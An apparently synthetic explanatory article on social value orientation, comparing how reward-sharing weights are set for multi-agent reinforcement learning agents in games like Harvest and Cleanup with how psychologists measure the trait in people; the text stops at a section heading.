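# Social value orientation, reward sharing and prosocial preferences in populations of learning agents

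## Mixed-motive games and the weight an agent gives to others

Social value orientation (SVO) is a term from social psychology for how much a person values other people's rewards relative to their own. Psychologists measure it by having people choose between ways of dividing money with one other person. Computer scientists apply the idea to artificial agents that learn by trial and error, training each agent on a blend of its own reward and the rewards of the agents around it. The blend can exclude the other agents' rewards or weight every agent's reward equally, in which case the whole group trains on a single team score. The usual aim is to get agents to cooperate in situations where they would all do worse if each pursued only its own reward.

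### Learning agents and equilibrium

In reinforcement learning an agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule by which it picks actions from what it observes) so as to collect more reward over time. The standard model for several such agents is the Markov game. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state once everyone has acted, and a reward function for each player. Often a player sees only part of the state, such as the squares around it on a map. Player i tries to maximise its expected discounted return,

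R_i = E[ r_i(0) + γ r_i(1) + γ² r_i(2) + … ],

where r_i(t) is its reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In the simplest set-up, each agent learns independently and treats the others as part of its environment. That environment changes as the others learn, so the convergence guarantees for a single learner no longer hold. Game theory still gives some idea of where learning can settle. A best response is the policy that earns an agent the most against given partners. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing its policy alone. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, note that if independent learners converge to deterministic strategies, those strategies form a Nash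 equilibrium, which is stable but not necessarily good for any of the agents.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the familiar example. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) build it from two rules: a player who defects gains 1, and a player who cooperates gives the other player 3. The payoffs follow, with the first player's payoff first.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
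|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First player defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Defection is therefore always the best response, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Each player then gets 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

### Mixed motives

*Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) sorts games by how far the players' interests coincide. Their interests are directly opposed in Go and identical in the card game Hanabi, where the players win or lose together. Mixed-motive games lie between these, because the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The economist Thomas Schelling, who introduced the term, used it to refer to "the mixture of mutual dependence and conflict, of partnership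 and competition".

Much research on groups of learning agents avoids mixed motives by giving every agent the same objective. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) objects that this removes the tension that makes cooperation a problem, because "cooperation is only interesting when defection pays". The objection is fair if the aim is to study how cooperation arises among agents with separate interests. It has less force for an engineer who owns all the agents and wants the group to do well. For that engineer, a shared objective is one possible setting of the reward, and whether it trains good policies is an open practical question.

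A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game in which each player can gain by defecting, although all do better if all cooperate. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two reasons for defecting, greed and fear. Greed applies when a player does better by exploiting cooperators than by joining them, and fear applies when a player does better by defecting than by cooperating among defectors. The Prisoner's Dilemma contains both, since a defector gets 4 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against another defector. Other games contain only one. In the Stag Hunt it is fear, because a player who trusts the others to cooperate has no reason to defect. The distinction matters for reward sharing because a player who defects out of fear may need only some assurance about the others, whereas greed remains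 a reason to defect even when everyone else cooperates.

### Harvest and Cleanup

Most experiments with prosocial learning agents use one of two small video games, in which agents move around a grid and earn a reward of 1 for every apple they eat. To cooperate, an agent has to discover a long sequence of moves rather than choose a single action, while the other agents are changing their behaviour too.

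Harvest models a shared resource that its users can exhaust. It originated in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017). Apples grow back faster when more uneaten apples remain nearby, and if none remain, none grow back until the episode ends. In the version of Hughes and colleagues, an empty spot has a 5% chance per step of growing an apple when at least three apples lie within two squares, 2% with two, 0.5% with one, and zero with none. An agent that eats the last apple in a patch gets the full reward for it, but every agent loses the apples the patch would have grown.

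Perolat and colleagues first trained a single agent alone on a small map, and it learned to harvest sustainably. Then they put twelve independent learners on a larger map. For about 900 episodes the agents were bad at finding apples, and the apples stayed plentiful. As the agents improved, they stripped the map, and at the low point the group collected less than half of what it had collected when its members moved at random. The harvest recovered later because fewer agents were on the map at any time, rather than because the agents showed restraint. They had learned to hit one another with a beam that removes its target from play for 25 steps.

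Hughes and colleagues introduced Cleanup, a public goods game in which someone must give something up to provide a benefit everyone can use. Apples grow in an orchard, while waste flows steadily into a river elsewhere on the map. Apple growth slows as the waste builds up and stops when it covers 40% of the river. Each episode begins with the river already past that point, so no agent can eat until one has cleaned. An agent must leave the orchard to clean, and the agents that stay behind get the apples it makes possible. Cooperating in Cleanup takes work, which an agent exploring at random is much less likely to discover than the restraint needed in Harvest.

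The two names cover a family of games. Hughes and colleagues replaced the removal beam with a fine, which costs the target 50 and the user 1. McKee and colleagues kept the fine and grouped the apples of Harvest into separate patches, so that an observer can count how often an agent eats the last apple of one. Both teams used groups of five. Melting Pot, a widely used collection of test games, contains versions for seven players under the names Commons Harvest and Clean Up, and Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, rewrote these to run at least fifty times faster. Map, growth rates and episode length differ as well, so a return of 500 in one paper and 1,000 in another do not rank the methods behind them. (Peysakhovich and Lerer also have a game called Harvest, a two-player game about waiting for plants to ripen, which is unrelated.)

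Games like these have too many possible policies to check the definition of a dilemma directly. Researchers instead train some policies to represent cooperation and others to represent defection, mix them in every proportion, and plot what each kind earns against the number of cooperators. The resulting plot, called a Schelling diagram, depends on how the cooperators were trained. Guo and colleagues trained theirs on a team reward. In the open version of Harvest they found fear without greed, since an agent among cooperators did best by cooperating too. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained cooperators with partial reward sharing and found that defectors always earned more reward, however many others cooperated. The two studies also used different maps, which may explain part of the disagreement. Still, a label such as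 "fear" or "greed" seems to describe a game together with a set of trained policies, rather than the game alone.

### One quantity, several notations

Let w be the weight an agent gives to others, and let the agent train on

training reward = (1 − w) × own reward + w × average reward of the others.

An agent with w = 0 is selfish, and an agent with w = 1 ignores its own reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, w = 1/2 changes the first player's payoffs as follows.

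| First player's choice, second player's choice | Own reward | Other's reward | Training reward at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cooperating is now better by 1 whatever the other player does. The best response switches somewhere between w = 0 and w = 0.5, and the switching point measures how hard it is to bring about cooperation in a given game.

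The literature writes this weight in several ways. Peysakhovich and Lerer call it α. Willis and colleagues, in both papers, use the share s that an agent keeps for itself, with the remaining 1 − s divided equally among the other n − 1 agents:

s × own reward + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × sum of the others' rewards.

The sum of the others' rewards divided by n − 1 is their average, so this is the same formula with s = 1 − w. Work on SVO uses an angle θ. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, train agents on

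cos θ × own reward + sin θ × average reward of the others.

Dividing the weight on others by the weight on oneself gives sin θ / cos θ in this version and w/(1 − w) in the first, hence

tan θ = w/(1 − w).

An angle θ corresponds to the weight w = tan θ/(1 + tan θ). At 0° the agent is selfish, at 90° it is purely altruistic, and at a negative angle it gains from others' losses. Between 0° and 90°, the cosine and sine add up to more than 1 (about 1.41 at 45°), so the training reward is somewhat larger than in the version with w. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, although it can affect how fast an agent learns. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) also starts from a weighted sum, with separate weights α and β for the rewards of self and others.

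Under a team reward, every agent trains on the sum or average of all agents' rewards. Each agent's reward counts equally, so s = 1/n and w = (n − 1)/n. The ratio w/(1 − w) is then n − 1, and the angle is arctan(n − 1), which increases with the number of agents.

| Group size | Share kept under team reward, s | Weight on others, w | SVO angle of team reward | Weight an agent at 45° gives each other agent, relative to itself |
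|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 45° | 1 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 0.80 | about 76° | 1/4 |
| 7 | 1/7 | 0.86 | about 80.5° | 1/6 |

The last column matters because papers often call an agent at 45° "prosocial" without further comment. The word fits well with two players, because the agent gives its partner's reward the same weight as its own, and Peysakhovich and Lerer reasonably call that setting "fully prosocial". With five players, the agent weighs its own reward against the average of the four others, so each of them gets a quarter of the weight it gives itself. Suppose the agent can give up one apple to clean the river, which brings each of the others half an apple. The group gains two apples and loses one. At 45° the agent's training reward changes by −0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25, so it stays in the orchard. On a team reward the change is −0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = +0.2, so it cleans. If "prosocial"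 agents fail to cooperate in a group of five, that is therefore not evidence that team reward would fail.

The labels from psychology can also confuse readers. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) lists the usual bands, with prosocial from 22.45° to 57.15° and altruistic above that. With three or more players, a team reward falls in the altruistic band, although the agent gives no other player's reward more weight than its own. The word "average" can be confusing too, because for groups larger than two, Peysakhovich and Lerer blended an agent's reward with the average over everyone, including the agent. In a group of five, the agent's own reward makes up a fifth of that average, so their α = 0.5 corresponds to w = 0.4, or about 34°.

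The conversion does not apply to one well-known form of SVO, in which McKee and colleagues treat the angle as a target. They compute a reward angle, whose tangent is the average reward of the others divided by the agent's own, and train the agent on its own reward minus a penalty proportional to the difference between this angle and the target. They write w for the strength of the penalty, which is a different quantity from the weight on others. Even with a target of 90°, the agent's own reward still counts in full. With a target of 45°, the penalty disappears whenever the agent earns as much as the others do on average, whether everyone earns 1 or everyone earns 10. This looks more like a preference for equality than a wish for others to prosper, and an angle of 45° can produce quite different agents under the penalty and under the weighted sum.

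Guo and colleagues varied the target angle in their games using the penalty form. In Coins, a two-player game in which taking a coin of the partner's colour earns 1 and makes the partner lose 2, the collective return rose from about 12 at 0° to 160 at 45° and 162 at 90°. In Clean Up, which has seven players, it was almost zero at 0°, 51 at 45°, 1,060 at 67.5° and 1,411 at 90°. An angle of 45° therefore produced nearly all of the gain in Coins but under 4% of it in Clean Up. I would not rely on the exact figures, because the games differ in many ways besides size and the penalty is not the weighted sum, but the arithmetic also leads us to expect that a larger group needs a larger angle.

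### Changing preferences and moving rewards

The same formula can describe two different arrangements. In the first, a designer changes an agent's objective by including other agents' rewards in its training signal, but every agent still receives exactly the reward the game assigns it. In the second, the agents remain self-interested and sign a contract that transfers reward between them. Willis and colleagues propose such a contract, which they call reward exchange. Each agent keeps a fixed share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so the group's total reward stays the same.

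In the same Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose a cooperator faces a defector. If the cooperator's preferences give half its weight to each player's reward, it trains on a reward of 2 but receives 0, while the defector receives 4. If both players have instead signed a contract to hand over half their rewards, each receives 2. When all agents in a simulation have the same weight, the two arrangements produce identical training signals, so a learning algorithm cannot distinguish them. They still differ in how much each agent receives and in which agents would agree to them.

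Willis and colleagues argue that a self-interested party has no good reason to adopt a preference that lowers its reward, but may well sign a contract that raises everyone's reward from 1 to 3. A contract requires a currency that all players value equally, a way to make the agreement binding, and everyone's signature. A preference needs none of these, and a designer can give it to a single agent among strangers, as Peysakhovich and Lerer did, but nothing compensates that agent if the strangers take advantage of it.

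In the Clean Up experiments of 2025, one of the seven agents became a full-time cleaner after training with reward exchange. It ate no apples, and its reward came from its share of what the others earned by eating them. One's view of this outcome depends heavily on whether it came from a contract or from altered preferences. Under the contract, this is a division of labour in which the cleaner is compensated, whereas it would have received nothing in return if altered preferences had produced the same behaviour.

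### Measuring how a group does

Prosocial training changes the reward an agent learns from, so that reward can't be used to measure how well the agent does. An agent at w = 1 may receive a high training reward while collecting nothing itself. Researchers therefore sum the environment rewards, before any preference terms are added, over an episode to get each agent's return. Perolat and colleagues argued that no single number can capture how well a group with mixed incentives is doing, and proposed several measures.

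Collective return is the sum of all agents' returns. (The formulas in the papers of Perolat and Hughes divide the sum by the length of the episode, which changes the scale and nothing else.) Median return is the return of the agent in the middle when one lines the agents up from poorest to richest. The equality score is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

equality = 1 − (sum of |R_i − R_j| over all ordered pairs of agents) / (2n × collective return).

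Four imaginary groups of five show how the measures come apart.

| Group | Returns | Collective return | Median return | Equality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All take turns cleaning and eating | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 100 | 20 | 1 |
| One agent eats, the others mostly clean | 110, 5, 5, 0, 0 | 120 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Three agents eat, two only clean | 20, 20, 20, 0, 0 | 60 | 20 | 0.6 |
| Hardly anyone cleans | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 10 | 2 | 1 |

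Collective return ranks the second group highest, though four of its five members get almost nothing. McKee and colleagues saw this pattern in their own altruistic populations and used the median for that reason. But the median cannot distinguish the first group from the third, because it does not reflect how little the bottom two members get. Equality gives a perfect score to the fourth group, whose members are all equally poor. A claim that some orientation "works better" needs support from at least collective return and one of the other two measures.

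The lowest possible equality score is 1/n, when one agent takes everything. That is 0.5 for a pair and 0.2 for a group of five, so scores from groups of different sizes are not directly comparable. The score also assumes a positive total return. The total can fall below zero where agents can fine each other 50 points, as it did on average for the selfish populations that McKee and colleagues trained in Cleanup, which had a mean collective return of −9.9. This makes the equality score of 0.16 that they report for those populations hard to interpret.

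## How social value orientation is measured in people

A programmer can set an artificial agent's weight on others directly, but psychologists have to infer a person's weight from choices. A single move in a Prisoner's Dilemma is poor evidence, because someone who defects may want the extra point, or may want mutual cooperation but expect the other player to defect. In 1968 David Messick and Charles McClintock removed this ambiguity with the decomposed game, in which one person alone decides what two people get. The Prisoner's Dilemma of the previous section consists of two such decisions, since each player either takes 1 or gives the other player 3. If only one person makes that choice, beliefs about what the other player will do no longer matter, and the choice reflects only what the person prefers.

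In 1973, Griesinger and Livingston represented each division of money as a point, with the chooser's amount on the horizontal axis and the other person's on the vertical axis. Suppose someone values a division at a × own amount + b × other's amount, and can pick any point on a circle centered at zero. The best point lies in the direction (a, b), at an angle θ where tan θ = b/a. This is the SVO angle from the previous section. A selfish individualist is at 0°, someone who wants the highest total is at 45°, and an altruist is at 90°. A competitor, who wants the largest lead over the other person, is at −45°. Psychologists had treated these as separate types, but Griesinger and Livingston placed them on a continuous scale.

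### Given and effective payoffs

Harold Kelley and John Thibaut built such preferences into interdependence theory, a general account of how people behave when their outcomes depend on each other's actions. They distinguished the given matrix, which lists the payoffs an experimenter announces, from the effective matrix, which lists the payoffs as the players value them. People act on the effective matrix, which can differ between two people in the same experiment.

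The table shows the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs as transformed by three types of player. A total-seeker adds the other player's payoff to their own. An equality-seeker subtracts half the difference between the two payoffs from their own. A competitor subtracts the other player's payoff from their own.

| Own choice, other's choice | Given payoffs (own, other) | Total-seeker | Equality-seeker | Competitor |
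|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4, 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 4 | 4 | −2 | −4 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The total-seeker weighs both payoffs equally, like the agent at w = 0.5 in the previous section, and so always does better by cooperating. The competitor scores 4 more by defecting, whatever the other player does. The equality-seeker does better by matching the other player, scoring 3 rather than 2 against a cooperator and 1 rather than −2 against a defector. Two equality-seekers therefore face a Stag Hunt, in which each cooperates only if they expect the other to. Psychologists usually call both total-seekers and equality-seekers "prosocial", although only total-seekers cooperate whatever they expect the other player to do.

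### Three instruments

All three common instruments consist of decomposed games. The shortest, the triple-dominance measure, was published by Van Lange and colleagues in 1997 and has nine items with three options each. Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues (2018), in *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, reproduce one item: 500 points for each person, 560 for oneself and 300 for the other, or 490 for oneself and 90 for the other. The second option gives the chooser the most points. The third gives the chooser 70 fewer points than the second but the largest lead over the other person (400 points). The first gives both the highest total and an equal split, so choosing it doesn't show whether the person prefers a higher total or equality. Respondents who pick the same kind of option at least six times out of nine are labelled accordingly, and the rest remain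 unclassified. The label doesn't indicate how much a person would give up.

Liebrand introduced the ring measure in 1984 and returned to it with McClintock in 1988. It places 24 divisions between oneself and another person at 15° intervals around Griesinger and Livingston's circle, and the respondent chooses between each pair of neighbours. On a circle of radius 100, for example, one choice is between 100 for oneself and 0 for the other, and 97 for oneself and 26 for the other. A respondent takes the first if their preferred angle is below 7.5° and the second if it is above. The researcher then adds up the amounts the respondent chose for themselves and for the other, and draws the two sums as an arrow from the centre. The arrow's direction is the SVO angle. Its length measures how consistent the choices were, because contradictory choices cancel out, and a perfectly consistent respondent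 produces an arrow twice as long as the radius. However, such a respondent can score only multiples of 15°, because a range of preferred angles, such as −7.5° to 7.5°, leads to the same 24 choices.

The slider measure comes from Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*. They began with four points that stand for the classic types: 50 for oneself and 100 for the other (altruist), 85 and 85 (prosocial), 100 and 50 (individualist), and 85 and 15 (competitor). Six straight lines connect these points, and each line is one item. The respondent marks the division they like best anywhere along it. The researcher averages the six amounts for self and the six for other, and computes

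SVO = arctan( (mean to other − 50) / (mean to self − 50) ).

The subtraction is needed because the four points lie around a circle centred on (50, 50) rather than on zero. Someone who allocates an average of 80 to themselves and 70 to the other scores arctan(20/30), or about 34°. The next table shows the scores of two idealised respondents on the paper form, which has nine marked points per line. Each cell lists the chooser's amount first.

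| Ends of the line | Individualist's choice | Equality-seeker's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 85, 85 to 85, 15 | anywhere | 85, 85 |
| 85, 15 to 100, 50 | 100, 50 | 100, 50 |
| 50, 100 to 85, 85 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
| 50, 100 to 85, 15 | 85, 15 | 63, 68 |
| 100, 50 to 50, 100 | 100, 50 | 75, 75 |
| 100, 50 to 85, 85 | 100, 50 | 85, 85 |
| **Mean** | 92.5, 44.2 to 55.8 | 82.2, 74.7 |
| **Score** | −7.82° to 7.82° | 37.48° |

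The individualist has a range of scores because every option on the first line gives them 85. Murphy and colleagues calculated scores for the other ideal types in the same way. A competitor scores −16.26°, someone who maximises the combined total scores between 37.09° and 52.91°, and an altruist scores 61.39°. They set the boundaries between types halfway between neighbouring scores. A person counts as competitive below −12.04°, individualistic from −12.04° to 22.45°, prosocial from 22.45° to 57.15°, and altruistic above 57.15°.

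### Reading a slider score

An altruist's weights correspond to an angle of 90°, but an altruist scores 61.39° on the slider measure. The slider score therefore differs from the angle in a reward formula, though the item list can be used to convert one to the other. Anyone who values divisions by a fixed weighted sum of the two payoffs will choose one end of every line, because the sum changes at a constant rate along a straight line. Their choice on a given item switches ends only when the ratio of their weights crosses a certain value, so very few scores are possible for such people.

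| Angle of the person's actual weights | Slider score |
|---|---|
| −90° to −23.2° | −16.26° |
| −23.2° to 0° | −7.82° |
| 0° to 22.4° | 7.82° |
| 22.4° to 23.2° | 28.6° |
| 23.2° to 45° | 37.09° |
| 45° to 66.8° | 52.91° |
| 66.8° to 90° | 61.39° |

A score of 37° is thus compatible with weighing the other person at anything from 43% to 100% of oneself. The conversion matters when researchers use the angle outside psychology, for example to set a learning agent's reward, to describe a language model that has completed the slider measure, or to compare people with drivers whose SVO was estimated by engineers from their driving.

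People's scores cluster at some of these values. The most common score in Murphy and colleagues' sample was 7.82°, the score of an individualist who gives the other person the full 85 when this does not reduce their own payoff. But many people score between the clusters, which a fixed weighted sum cannot explain. They may care about equality, value each additional point less, or answer inconsistently.

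*Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives* (Bakker and Dijkstra, 2021) found that the slider sorts random answers unevenly into types. The slider's items may explain this. Someone who marks the middle of every line averages 80 for self and 62.5 for other, which gives an angle of 22.6°, just inside the prosocial band. Inattentive respondents will therefore tend to look like moderate people near the most important boundary. Researchers can catch many of them by checking whether the six answers imply a consistent ranking of the four types.

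### High totals or equal shares

The six main items cannot distinguish people who want the largest total from people who want equal payoffs, because a perfectly consistent person of either type can score around 37°. Murphy and colleagues added nine optional items to separate them. Each item is a line of possible splits that crosses the diagonal, where both people get the same amount. One runs from 100 for self and 50 for other to 70 for self and 100 for other. Someone who wants equal payoffs chooses the crossing point, where each person gets 81.25 and the total is 162.5. Someone who wants the largest total chooses the far end, accepting 70 for themselves because the total there is 170.

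The researcher measures how far each respondent's choices are, on average, from the equal allocations and from those with the highest totals. Dividing the first distance by the sum of the two gives an index from 0 (always equal) to 1 (always the highest total). Among 79 people who answered prosocially throughout, 29% always chose the highest total, the most common single pattern, and the rest were spread widely. Murphy and colleagues report conflicting summary figures. Their median of 0.571 would put most people closer to the highest totals, but they also count 54% as closer to equality. Under either figure, "prosocial" covers two sizeable groups, one favouring equality and the other high totals.

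Whether one angle can describe both aims therefore depends partly on definitions. Pletzer and colleagues define prosocials as people who "equalize and/or maximize joint outcomes", which puts both aims under one label. Ackermann, Fleiss and Murphy (2013) instead describe social preferences with a utility function that can contain separate terms for one's own outcome, the other's outcome and combinations of the two, so a gap between outcomes can have its own weight. *Reinforcement Learning, Social Value Orientation, and Decision Making* applies this approach to learning agents. Its models had separate terms for altruism and inequality aversion, and the resulting agents differed from selfish ones much as prosocial people differed from others in a repeated game of trust.

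A single social value orientation angle works well enough when the fair outcome also has the highest total, as when both players cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It fails when helping the group leaves the helper with less than the others. In Cleanup, a player who wanted the highest total would keep clearing the river while others ate, but a player who wanted equality would want a turn in the orchard.

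### How people are distributed, and how stable the scores are

Murphy and colleagues gave all three instruments to 56 students in sessions a week apart, with a lottery that paid out some of their choices. Averaged over instruments and sessions, 59% of respondents were classified as prosocial, 35% as individualistic and 3% as competitive, and the rest could not be classified. The three instruments produced similar results but differed in how consistent those results were between sessions.

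| Instrument | Interval | People tested twice | Same type both times | Correlation between angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple dominance | 1 week | 46 | 70% | none (labels only) |
| Ring | 2 weeks | 44 | 68% | 0.60 |
| Slider | 1 week | 46 | 89% | 0.92 |

The longer interval puts the ring at a slight disadvantage, but the ring also did worse within a single session, where only 55% of respondents gave fully consistent answers on it, against 98% of the same people on the slider. Ring scores correlated slightly more strongly with slider scores (0.65 on average) than with ring scores from another session.

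The correlation of 0.92 was probably high by chance, because the sample was small. In *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure*, de Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra (2022) list later studies that found correlations of 0.79 over a week among 872 people and 0.60 over three months among 86 students. They also followed 495 members of a representative Dutch panel, who filled in the slider every month from January to June 2021. January and June scores correlated at 0.66, and neighbouring months at 0.75 to 0.84. Among the 230 people with usable answers in all six months, the intra-class correlation was 0.78, meaning that lasting differences between people accounted for roughly four fifths of the variation in scores. The average score was 28.4°. Each month, between 67% and 76% of respondents were prosocial or altruistic, and at most one was competitive.

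About 12% of the panel changed type from one month to the next, most often people close to the boundary at 22.45°. The other 88% kept the same type, but much of that agreement could arise by chance, because two random draws from a population that is 70% prosocial would match 58% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement was still substantial, with kappa rising from 0.65 at the start to 0.79 at the end. Because much of the switching comes from small changes in angle near the boundary, de Matos Fernandes and colleagues advise researchers to use the angle instead of the types.

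They conclude that SVO qualifies as a personality trait. Their evidence supports this for hypothetical choices over half a year, but two earlier findings leave some doubt. In an Argentine study, students' results from two sessions correlated at 0.75 when no money was at stake and only 0.35 when it was, although the paid group had just 62 students. Van Lange found in 1999 that only 59% of people kept the same type over 19 months, as measured with the two older instruments. Some psychologists also argue that situations can temporarily bring out a cooperative or competitive motive, and someone who answers the same questionnaire the same way every month could still respond to such situations.

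### How well SVO predicts cooperation

The meta-analysis *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, Parks and Joireman, 2009) pooled 82 studies and found a correlation of 0.30 between SVO and cooperation. If half of a population were prosocial and half of the whole population cooperated, a correlation of 0.30 would mean that 65% of the prosocial people cooperated, compared with 35% of the others. The difference is clear across a group, but many individuals do the opposite of what their type suggests.

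The correlation was weaker in studies that paid participants for their decisions (0.23) than in studies that did not (0.39). The lower figure is more relevant for predicting behaviour with real stakes. Murphy and colleagues found a similar correlation, 0.24, when 100 people completed the slider measure and then played one Prisoner's Dilemma, with a lottery for real payment in both tasks.

Later meta-analyses found correlations of similar size, though they reuse many of the same experiments, so they are not fully independent replications. Pletzer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.32 across 39 samples. *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) compared 51 personality traits across 770 studies. SVO had the strongest relation to prosocial behaviour, with a correlation of 0.26 across 248 samples, followed by guilt proneness at 0.22. The strength of the relation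 between SVO and prosocial behaviour varied by game.

| Decision | Samples | Correlation with SVO |
|---|---|---|
| Divide money with someone who has no say (Dictator Game) | 37 | 0.32 |
| Propose a division that the other can reject (Ultimatum Game) | 24 | 0.24 |
| Accept or reject such a proposal | 25 | −0.03 |
| Send money that grows on the way and may not come back (Trust Game) | 15 | 0.27 |
| Return some of the money received | 6 | 0.40 |
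| Cooperate in a social dilemma | 182 | 0.28 |

SVO predicts behaviour best when a person can safely take advantage of someone else, such as when they hold money that another player has entrusted to them. It does not predict whether people accept a proposed division. The correlation between SVO and behaviour also varies widely across studies. Thielmann and colleagues estimate that the true correlation in a new study could lie anywhere from about 0 to 0.53.

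They add that part of SVO's advantage over other traits probably comes from how it is measured. Psychologists measure other traits with questionnaires about feelings and habits, whereas each SVO item is a small game about dividing money. One of the six slider items is essentially a Dictator Game, so SVO's correlation with the Dictator Game partly reflects measuring the same behaviour twice. This objection applies less to social dilemmas, where a person also has to guess what others will do.

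Pletzer and colleagues examined that guess. Prosocial people expected more cooperation from others than individualists and competitors did (a correlation of 0.21), and people who expected cooperation were much more likely to cooperate (0.63). In a statistical model that combined the three relations, expectations accounted for 0.12 of the total correlation of 0.32 between SVO and cooperation. The data are correlational, and people may justify a cooperative choice afterwards by saying that they expected one in return. Still, expectations were far more strongly related to cooperation than SVO was. One would expect this if many prosocial people are equality-seekers, who face a Stag Hunt. That cannot be the whole explanation, because expectations were also strongly related to cooperation among individualists and competitors (0.58, against 0.68 among prosocials).

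### The Centipede Game

Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour*, studied SVO in a game where trust builds over several moves. In their Centipede Game, two players take turns either ending the game or passing. The pot starts at 40 units and grows by a fixed amount at each of six steps. Whoever ends the game takes 75% of the pot and leaves 25% to the other player. A purely selfish second player would end the game at the last step. Knowing this, a selfish first player would end it one step earlier. By the same reasoning at each earlier step, the first player would end the game on the first move.

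The experimenters recruited participants online and varied what happens if neither player ever takes. Both players get nothing in the zero-end version (164 people) and split the pot equally in the fair-end version (162 people). Everyone first completed the six slider items, with a 10% chance of real payment, and then played two rounds.

Pairs passed all six times in an estimated 24.8% of fair-end games but only 0.6% of zero-end games, after adjusting for round, age and sex. In the fair-end version, the share of games that stopped at the first step fell from 30% in the first round to 15% in the second, so people became more trusting with experience.

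SVO made a smaller difference than changing the ending, which moved the average final step by about one. Over both versions, the average game ended at step 2.92 when neither player was prosocial, 3.20 when one was and 3.43 when both were (counting six passes as step 7), a difference of about half a step between none and both. A higher score for either player raised the odds of a later ending, with odds ratios of 1.25 for the first player (95% interval 1.02 to 1.54) and 1.33 for the second (1.08 to 1.64). Both intervals come close to 1, which would mean no effect, and Saponara and colleagues present this part of the analysis as exploratory. The slider task may also have primed people to think about sharing before they played, although it would have done so in both versions.

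In the fair-end version, many people with individualistic scores also passed. Saponara and colleagues suggest that the prospect of an equal split encouraged them to cooperate. They also fitted an evolutionary model in which each player values their own payoff plus δ times the partner's, so that δ equals the tangent of the SVO angle. The best fit was δ = 0.1 for the zero-end version and 0.4 for the fair-end version, or about 6° and 22°. Both groups came from the same pool of participants, so they are unlikely to have started with a fourfold difference in concern for others. Either the ending changed how much people cared, which would be evidence against a fixed trait, or δ partly reflects a motive missing from the model, plausibly a wish for equal shares. Only the fair-end version lets players end with equal, positive payoffs, and because the model has no separate term for equality, passing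 to reach that outcome would raise the fitted δ.

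## Full team reward and sharing within smaller teams

A full team reward turns a mixed-motive game into a common-interest game, because anything that raises one agent's reward also raises everyone else's. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, this makes cooperating the better choice whatever the other player does.

A set of policies that earns the highest possible total is always a Nash equilibrium of such a game, since no agent can raise the total by changing its own policy. But there can also be worse equilibria. In the Clean Up game of Guo and colleagues, apples grow only if at least three agents clean the river. If nobody is cleaning, a single agent that starts cleaning won't make any apples grow, so it has no reason to start, even though it would share in any harvest. Learning can also end far below what the group could achieve. When Willis and colleagues trained seven agents on a team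 reward in Commons Harvest, the group collected less than a single agent had collected alone, so every member would have received more if one had harvested and the other six had stayed out of the way.

### Finding one's own part in a shared total

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions led to a reward, and a team reward makes it harder. Suppose a good decision adds d to an agent's own reward, and each agent's reward varies independently between episodes with standard deviation σ. An agent that trains on its own reward has to detect d against noise of size σ. If it trains on the sum of n agents' rewards, the noise grows to σ√n while d stays the same, so the agent needs about n times as many episodes to detect the effect. Averaging the rewards instead doesn't help, because it divides both the effect and the noise by n.

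This estimate applies to decisions that affect only the agent's own reward. Cleaning a river mostly benefits other agents, so its effect can show up in a team reward even though it is largely missing from the agent's individual reward.

*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) proves that a shared reward moves each agent's policy in the right direction on average, but that every update also includes noise from the other agents' chance successes and failures. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the agent's own output can remove some of this noise without changing the average direction. In the paper's experiment with nine language-model agents, training with a signal of this kind was faster than training with the plain shared reward and tolerated twice the learning rate.

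### Lazy agents and value decomposition

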